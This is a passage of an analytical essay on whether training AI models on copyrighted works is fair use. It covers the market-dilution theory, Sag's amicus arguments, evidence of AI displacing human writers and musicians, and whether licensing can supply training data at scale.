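Neither judge fully answers the other. Alsup's comparison ignores scale, which is what worries the Office. Chhabria explains why the losses could be large, but not why competition that copyright law ordinarily tolerates becomes a copyright harm when there is more of it. His discussion is also dicta, meaning it wasn't needed for the result, since Meta would have won either way. Alsup's remarks supported his finding on the fourth factor, but they were brief.

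### The arguments before Judge Stein

Sag's brief in the OpenAI litigation is dated 29 October 2026. In *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*, Hendrix (2026) reports that Stein accepted it and 55 others on 6 November, and lists Sag among those supporting neither party. Sag wants Stein to put expressive substitution at the centre of the fair use analysis, according to Emory Law's *Sag files amicus brief in litigation against OpenAI and Microsoft*.

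Sag argues in the brief that individual rights are "a poor fit for the speculative collective harms" that plaintiffs describe as market dilution. A copyright belongs to one owner and covers one work, while dilution affects a whole genre. In a blog post about the brief, Sag calls dilution a "losing theory" that is unpersuasive in principle and "will be impossible to prove in practice". The brief also cites an August 2026 paper by Zheng Dai and David Gifford on how often image generators' outputs cannot be attributed to particular training images. If text models behave the same way, an author would struggle to show that copying her book, rather than millions of others, harmed her.

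An economist could estimate the effect of AI books on sales by comparing genres where they are common with genres where they are rare, and Meta's own expert in *Kadrey* tried to measure an effect on sales. Showing how much of a loss came from the use of copyrighted training data would be much harder.

Sag concedes that a court may count "indirect expressive substitution" as harm when a developer extracts information from a particular source and uses it to make a direct substitute for that source, which could remove the incentive to produce the original. This is narrower than the indirect substitution that Chhabria discussed, because it concerns one source rather than a whole genre. It seems to cover a chatbot that answers questions with the findings of a newspaper's investigation, so that people no longer read the newspaper. The Office made a similar point about RAG, that someone who gets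 what they need from the answer will not pay for the original.

The concession is hard to reconcile with the rest of Sag's theory and with the law in New York. The chatbot may take mostly unprotected facts from the investigation. In the Google Books case, whose reasoning binds Stein, the appeals court imagined a student who learns from a snippet the year Franklin Roosevelt contracted polio and no longer needs to buy the biography. The court did not count that lost sale as harm, because the biographer had no copyright in the date. News publishers would have to explain why facts delivered by a chatbot are different. Their best answer is probably that a chatbot can give away the substance of an article every day, rather than the single fact in the snippet.

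The brief's table of authorities does not list the Part 3 report. Sag was more direct in September, when he discussed the Justice Department's statement of interest in the same litigation. He called dilution a "particularly expansive theory of market harm" asserted by the Copyright Office, and wrote that the Department had rejected it persuasively. In a footnote, the Department called the Register's reasoning for endorsing dilution "threadbare". It added that courts owe the Office no deference under *Loper Bright*, a 2024 decision in which the Supreme Court told judges to interpret statutes for themselves. The Department is not a neutral critic, since it belongs to the administration that tried to remove Perlmutter, and it mentioned her lawsuit in its filing.

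The Department also gave the example of Joan Didion, who as a teenager typed out Hemingway's stories to learn how his sentences worked. Nobody thinks she owed him money each time she published a book. The example has the same weakness as Alsup's comparison to schoolchildren, because Didion could write only her own books.

Several others oppose dilution. Edward Lee, a co-author of Sag's ROSS brief, argues that it conflicts with the Constitution. OpenAI (2026) told Stein that the theory is "not legally cognizable". Authors Alliance warns that "a legal rule does not stay attached to the technology that prompted it" (quoted in Kang 2026, *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation*). A court that accepted dilution for chatbots would have to explain why it should not apply to any other tool that learns from existing works and makes new ones cheaper to produce.

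The Copyright Alliance answered the defendants in October 2026. It argued that the harm to copyright owners is cognizable, that a transformative purpose would not decide the case alone, and that the defendants rely too much on *Kadrey* and *Bartz*. It said fair use depends on the facts of each case, so earlier decisions cannot supply the categorical rules that OpenAI wants. That is a fair reply to anyone who treats the issue as closed, but it is less useful on dilution itself, because the Alliance's evidence of market harm consists largely of licensing deals. The Alliance had defended dilution more directly in its 2023 comments to the Office, saying that generative AI often harms "a creator's overall body of work or even the market more broadly".

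The Third Circuit's decision against ROSS is the later ruling that comes closest to the question. Montgomery-Reeves gave weight to direct competition, which helps plaintiffs who can point to a rival product, but a thousand unrelated romances are very different from a search engine built to rival Westlaw. Dilution has also come up in California. The *Brief of Amici Curiae Copyright Law Professors* (2026) opposed it in *Concord v. Anthropic*, a case about song lyrics. In the litigation over the Mosaic language models, the *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation and Chamber of Progress* (2026) warned that allowing "speculative competitive harms" to influence fair use would impede useful general-purpose tools.

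### Evidence that AI displaces human work

The best evidence for the Office's position concerns style. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers* (2025), Tuhin Chakrabarty, Jane Ginsburg and Paramveer Dhillon asked writers trained in graduate creative-writing programmes to imitate 50 award-winning authors in excerpts of up to 450 words. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini did the same. The researchers then showed pairs of excerpts to 159 expert and lay readers without saying which came from a machine.

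When the models were given ordinary prompts, the experts strongly preferred the human writing. The odds ratio for quality was 0.13, where 1 means no preference and higher numbers favour AI. Lay readers' preferences were mixed. The researchers then fine-tuned ChatGPT by training it further on an individual author's complete works, and the experts preferred the AI writing. The odds ratio rose to 1.87 for quality and 8.16 for faithfulness to the author's style. Fine-tuning and generating the text cost a median of $81 per author, which the researchers put at 99.7% less than a professional writer's usual pay. Their figure excludes the work of turning raw output into a publishable book.

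The study measured preferences for short passages, not purchases of novels, and stronger models have since replaced the ones it tested. It also supports the Office more on fine-tuned models than on general chatbots. Still, it raises a hard case for Sag. A company could buy a novelist's books, cheaply fine-tune a model on them, and sell new stories in her style that readers prefer to skilled human imitations. If the stories copy no protected expression, she has suffered no expressive substitution. Sag might apply his exception for direct substitutes for a particular source, but he would then be counting harm from the imitation of style, which copyright allows.

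The evidence from music gives the Office less support. The streaming service Deezer reported in *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (2026) that it receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all uploads on peak days, but that they account for only 1–3% of streams. In 2025, up to 85% of the streams of such tracks were fraudulent, with nobody really listening. If that proportion still holds, genuine listening to fully AI-generated music makes up less than half a percent of all streams. But Deezer labels these tracks and keeps them out of its recommendations, so the share could be higher on services that do neither.

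The Office cited a man whom prosecutors accused of collecting more than $10 million by fraudulently streaming thousands of AI songs. The case is poor evidence that listeners are choosing AI music over music made by people, because he allegedly faked the audience. The alleged fraud would have reduced other musicians' royalties just as much if he had written the songs himself.

Some listeners choose AI music. *Competition from AI music, Country Girls Make Do* (Sag, 2025) described a raunchy parody country song that went viral and AI acts with hundreds of thousands of monthly listeners on Spotify. It also cited a survey in which a third of Americans accepted AI-written instrumentals and over a quarter did not mind AI vocals. Sag assumed that AI threatens stock photographers and digital artists, but left open whether musicians face the same threat or whether AI songs will feed off mainstream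 music without replacing the people who make it.

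## Whether licensing can supply training data

When a developer trains on a novel without permission, the novelist may lose both sales and the fee the developer would have paid for a licence. Whether the lost fee counts as harm depends partly on whether developers could realistically buy licences for the material they need. The Office thinks some of them could, but Sag thinks the developers of leading language models never will.

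### The Office's preference for a voluntary market

Courts count lost licence fees under the fourth factor only if the licensing market is "traditional, reasonable, or likely to be developed". The U.S. Copyright Office thought the markets for some kinds of work met this test. Stock photo agencies, national news outlets, record companies and film studios control large catalogues, so a developer can license many works in one contract. Shutterstock, a stock photo company, made $104 million from AI licensing in 2023, and the academic publisher Wiley expected $44 million from its deals. Some developers had trained models entirely on licensed or public domain works, most often for music.

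The Office was less confident that licensing could work for the rest of the internet. The owners of millions of product reviews, forum comments and personal blogs are hard to find, and a contract could cost more than the text is worth for training. The Office concluded that copying without a licence counts against fair use where developers can get the licences they need, but that the fourth factor may favour the developer where the barriers are insurmountable, because "there will be no functioning market to harm".

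The Office recommended that the government let voluntary licensing grow on its own. It considered a compulsory licence, which lets anyone use a work without the owner's consent at a royalty fixed by law, but found little support for one among copyright owners or technology companies. Such licences are hard to remove once an industry depends on them. If the market fails for a particular kind of work, the Office would first consider extended collective licensing. In ordinary collective licensing, one organisation licenses works on behalf of the owners who join it, as ASCAP does for music performance. Under the extended form, the organisation negotiates a price with users and may license every work of a given kind, including those of owners who never joined, unless an owner opts out.

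The White House has since moved in a similar direction on licensing, though not on fair use. According to Jurcys and Fenwick's *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026), it suggested in March 2026 that Congress explore voluntary licensing but leave the fair use question to the courts.

### What the existing deals buy

In *The False Hope of Content Licensing at Internet Scale*, Sag (2025) cites the Part 3 report for the content industries' eagerness to license their works. Many people conclude from this eagerness, and from existing deals, that developers can license their training data and should have to. Sag calls these inferences "unsound". The Office did not draw the first inference either, since it wrote that the growing market does not show that licensing is feasible "at scale for all AI training needs". But it left open the possibility of licensing at that scale, which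 Sag rules out for leading language models.

Sag begins with what the licensing deals cover. Google and OpenAI both pay Reddit, which does not own the copyright in its users' posts and so could not sue anyone for infringing it. They seem to pay mainly for reliable access to the posts. In Sag's account, OpenAI's deals with the publishers Axel Springer and News Corp buy access to paywalled articles and the right to show summaries of them in ChatGPT. He accepts that there is a case for licensing this second use, a form of retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), because the answers often quote or closely paraphrase the articles.

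Publishers suspect that developers choose these descriptions for legal reasons. Stratton (2025), in *Market-Based Licensing for Publishers’ Works Is Feasible. Big Tech Agrees*, points out that evidence of a market for training licences would weaken a fair use defence, so a developer has reason to call a licence an "access agreement". Stratton, a former deputy general counsel of the Association of American Publishers, also cites evidence from a lawsuit that some of the contracts permit training. Sag himself has "no doubt" that some deals cover it. Most contracts are confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the money is for training rather than access.

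Brookings' *Same gatekeepers, new tollbooths in the AI content licensing market* (2026) rejects the division between paying for training and paying for retrieval. It argues that retrieval is useless without a model that can write, and that developers built that model partly from publishers' articles, so a price for retrieval alone leaves the training unpaid. This is a reasonable argument about what publishers should charge, but it does not show that the existing deals paid for training, and it implies that many did not.

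### 316,000 years of the *New York Times*

Sag's main argument is about quantity. Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens. Sag and Yu calculated that the *New York Times* would need about 316,000 years to write that much. Dividing one number by the other gives the newspaper's assumed output:

15,000,000,000,000 tokens ÷ 316,000 years ≈ 47 million tokens a year

That is about 130,000 tokens a day, or roughly 100,000 words, which is plausible for a large newspaper. Even if the *Times* had published at this rate since its founding in 1851, its entire archive would contain about 8 billion tokens, less than 0.1% of Llama 3's training data.

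The figure shows that no single publisher can supply enough text to train a large language model, but developers can license from many. Dow Jones has made AI agreements with nearly 4,000 news publishers, according to Stratton. If each wrote as much as the *Times*, together they would need 79 years to produce enough text, rather than the 316,000 the *Times* would need alone. Most write far less, so it would take much longer, but their archives could supply some of the text immediately.

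Books would help more. Stratton counts about 110 members of the publishers' association and notes that one publisher's licence could cover more than 100,000 titles. On the generous assumption that all 110 had 100,000 titles of 100,000 tokens each, their combined lists would come to 1.1 trillion tokens, about 7% of what Meta used. Developers can also add text that needs no negotiation. The U.S. Copyright Office cited a company that had collected more than two trillion tokens of legal, financial and general text that the company considered lawful to train on, though the collection's makers recommended it mainly for small or specialised models.

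These sources together still fall well short of 15 trillion tokens, so Sag's conclusion holds even if publishers license together, at least for models trained on that much text. Sag adds that even 316,000 years of the *Times* would lack the variety that a general model needs. He compares such content to the cherry on a sundae to argue that a small amount of it cannot replace the rest of the training data.

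The calculation also counts all tokens equally, although some are more useful than others. Developers sometimes give high-quality text more weight in training, and they may learn to build good models from less data. The Office thought that their willingness to invest in such methods would depend partly on what the law required. Sag replies that we can learn nothing about the leading models from small or specialised ones. His reply fairly describes how developers work now, but they have been able to copy the web for free, so they have had little reason to find out how well they could do without it.

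### Professional works and the rest of the web

Stratton agrees that licensing the entire internet raises separate problems, and takes no position on them. He calls the subject a "red herring". He claims that developers can license the works of professional writers, most of which belong to publishers and news organisations.

He estimates that contracts with 15 news groups would cover between 10% and 13% of the web addresses in three datasets, or parts of them, used to train language models. This supports his point about the number of contracts, but about 87% or more of the addresses lie outside those groups, which supports Sag's point about coverage. The datasets are also a poor guide to the web as a whole, because OpenAI built the original from pages that Reddit users had linked to and liked, and the other two imitate it.

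Stratton's evidence on cost is OpenAI's $157 billion valuation in October 2024 and an admission by the venture capital firm a16z that a multi-billion-dollar company might be able to afford licences. A valuation shows that a company can raise money, but not what the licences would cost. At the *Bartz* settlement's rate of $3,000 per book, the roughly 190,000 books in Books3, a pirated dataset that several developers used, would cost $570 million. This is only a rough guide, because settling a piracy claim probably costs more than an ordinary licence. A large developer could pay that much, but most start-ups could not. Sag and his co-authors had warned the Office that licensing would favour the biggest companies. The Office answered that this was a matter for antitrust law.

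Sag and Stratton both rely on the fact that a single work contributes little to a model. Sag says that the marginal value of any one book or post is approximately zero, so nobody would bother to negotiate for it. Stratton quotes Meta's statement that training data is "highly substitutable" and concludes that a developer who cannot agree on terms with one publisher can leave its books out. Both conclusions are sound. A blogger is unlikely to receive an offer, and a publisher that refuses one cannot delay a model's development.

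The two men are therefore mostly talking about different bodies of work, and both can be right. Licences could cover most of the books and journalism that a developer wants but only a small part of its text. A court could then require permission for the books and journalism and excuse the copying of the rest, as the Office's approach allows. Sag's argument about scale doesn't count against that result, because the difficulty of finding a million bloggers doesn't excuse a developer from paying HarperCollins. To reject the result, he needs his separate argument that training is non-expressive use, and he says himself that the impossibility of licensing at scale does not settle the fair use question.

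### An ASCAP for language models

Sag thinks collective licensing would fail at paying rightsholders, even if it solved the problem of finding a million bloggers. ASCAP can divide its royalties because it has data on which songs people play, but nobody can reliably trace which books or posts influenced a chatbot's answer. A similar organization for language models would therefore have to divide its money equally among everyone with a claim, including anyone whose social media posts were in the training data. ASCAP pays nothing to members who have earned less than the cost of paying them, with thresholds of $1 for a direct deposit and $100 for a cheque.

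If developers paid $1 billion a year and 200 million people had a claim, each would get $5 before costs, and the organisation paying them would first have to find them. Sag expects only large owners, who already have deals, to receive any money. He compares the arrangement to a tax or the sale of indulgences.

Instead of dividing money equally, an organisation could pay by length or type of work. This would not require tracing any work's influence, because a developer knows, or could record, which texts it copied. The organisation could also cover a narrower group. The *Bartz* settlement assigned money to about 500,000 listed books, which is manageable because books have identifiable publishers and authors. Extended collective licensing could work the same way for books or photographs, and the Office proposed it only for specific kinds of work. Such licensing would also address Sag's doubt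 about whether existing organisations, such as the Copyright Clearance Center, have permission from enough owners to sell AI licences. People who post online would still not receive meaningful sums under any of these approaches.

The market is not reaching smaller owners by itself. Jurcys and Fenwick put the number of deals between copyright owners and AI companies at about 280 in April 2026, but Brookings found local newspapers, non-English publishers and individual journalists "effectively absent" from the market. Sag's argument predicts this, although the Brookings commentary recommends the opposite remedy, a licence set by statute from which publishers could opt out to make their own deals. According to Stratton, publishers strongly oppose both compulsory and extended collective licensing because they want to choose who uses their works and on what terms.

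### The circularity problem

Suppose a newspaper asks a developer for $10 million to license its articles, and the developer trains on them without paying. If the training is fair use, the developer never owed the money and the newspaper has lost nothing. A court that counts the unpaid $10 million as harm when deciding whether the training is fair use has already assumed that it isn't.

In *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco* (1994), a case about an oil company's photocopying of journal articles, the federal appeals court in New York recognised that the fourth factor would always favour the copyright owner if every unpaid fee counted. It therefore counted only fees from markets that are traditional, reasonable or likely to develop, and the U.S. Copyright Office adopted the same test. Texaco lost, partly because it could have bought a licence through the Copyright Clearance Center.

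The test reduces the circularity but does not remove it, because whether a market for training licences is likely to develop depends largely on whether courts require them. The Office acknowledged that the unsettled law distorts the market in both directions, since some developers buy licences to avoid lawsuits while others rely on fair use and buy none. The number of deals is therefore weak evidence of what either side would do if the law were clear. The Office's approach is also open to the publishers' complaint about a "volume discount", because a developer who copies from enough people can argue that licensing is impossible.

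Judges have disagreed about whether to count lost fees for training licences. Alsup and Chhabria both refused to in the two San Francisco cases, but the trial judge in *ROSS* counted harm to a potential market for AI training data. *Texaco* binds Judge Stein in New York, so the news publishers' existing deals may matter more in the OpenAI litigation than similar evidence did in California. OpenAI can answer, as Sag does, that many of those deals were for access or summaries. Fees for access are less circular, because a newspaper can charge readers and developers to get past its paywall whether or not training is fair use.

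### Filters and licences for outputs

Sag is more optimistic about licences for what models produce. In "Copyright's Jagged Frontier", he draws on the economist Ronald Coase's idea that legal rules are where bargaining starts, and complains that scholars have concentrated on fair use and neglected the bargaining that follows. The output filters he considers necessary will block some material that users want and owners would be willing to sell, so the two sides will have a reason to make a deal.

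Sag's model is YouTube's Content ID, which compares uploaded videos with files that copyright owners supply. When it finds a match, the owner can block the video or take a share of its advertising revenue. Sag reports that the system has paid owners more than $12 billion, and that they have chosen money over blocking in more than 90% of claims. He also recognises its drawbacks for users. In *Internet Safe Harbors and the Transformation of Copyright Law*, Sag (2017) warned that automated enforcement can burden fair use and leave private companies to decide what people may post.

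Output licences avoid the circularity problem when the output would otherwise infringe. A company that lets users make videos of Mickey Mouse generally needs Disney's permission even if its training was fair use. But these licences don't solve the training data problem, because Disney can sell the use of its characters without supplying the rest of what a model learns from. The Snoopy problem also makes it harder to match AI outputs to an owner's works than to match videos on YouTube, since a new drawing may not closely resemble any file the owner has supplied.

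Sag saw early signs of a licensing market in the deals of late 2025, but those deals have had very different outcomes. Roytburg (2025) reported in Fortune that on 11 December 2025 Disney announced it would invest $1 billion in OpenAI and let more than 200 characters appear in Sora, OpenAI's video generator. Sag told Wired that day, in a passage that Currier (2025) reposted, that both sides were accepting that neither would "score an absolute victory". OpenAI announced on 24 March 2026 that it was closing Sora, and the partnership ended before Disney's investment went through, according to DoNews' *奥特曼没实现的迪士尼梦，被张一鸣做了* (2026). The Information's *OpenAI's Plan To Revive Sora* attributes the closure to a wider effort to cut projects that used too much computing power.

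The collapse therefore does not show that output licensing failed, but the deal is no longer an example of its success. Disney has since made other arrangements. In August it agreed with TikTok to bring fan-made shorts with its characters to Disney+ (Lang, 2026, *Disney And TikTok Partner On Fan-Made Shorts For Disney+*). In November it began working with Adobe on AI models tailored to its own properties (Manfredi, 2026, *Disney, Adobe Launch Strategic Partnership to Advance AI-Powered Storytelling*). A studio that builds models around its own films keeps control of both the training material and the outputs.

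The music deals have lasted longer. Universal settled its lawsuit against Udio and licensed its recordings and songs to the company, according to Chambers' *Trade Marks and Copyright 2026* (2026). Warner settled with both Udio and Suno in November 2025. By September 2026 the Suno licence was in operation with the company's v6 models. Warner's chief executive, Robert Kyncl, told staff in a note that artists and songwriters would share in revenue from Suno's more than 2 million paying subscribers. The note, obtained by Axios and reported in *Warner Music CEO says "creation-based" revenue for artists and songwriters* (2026), listed Udio among the partners that had yet to launch their products.

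These deals support Sag's prediction that disputes over AI can end in licensing markets, and the Office's view that voluntary licensing could work for popular music. A few companies control much of the recorded music that developers want, so Suno could get a large catalogue from one negotiation with Warner. Developers can't license the text of the web this way, because nobody holds the rights to a comparable share of it.
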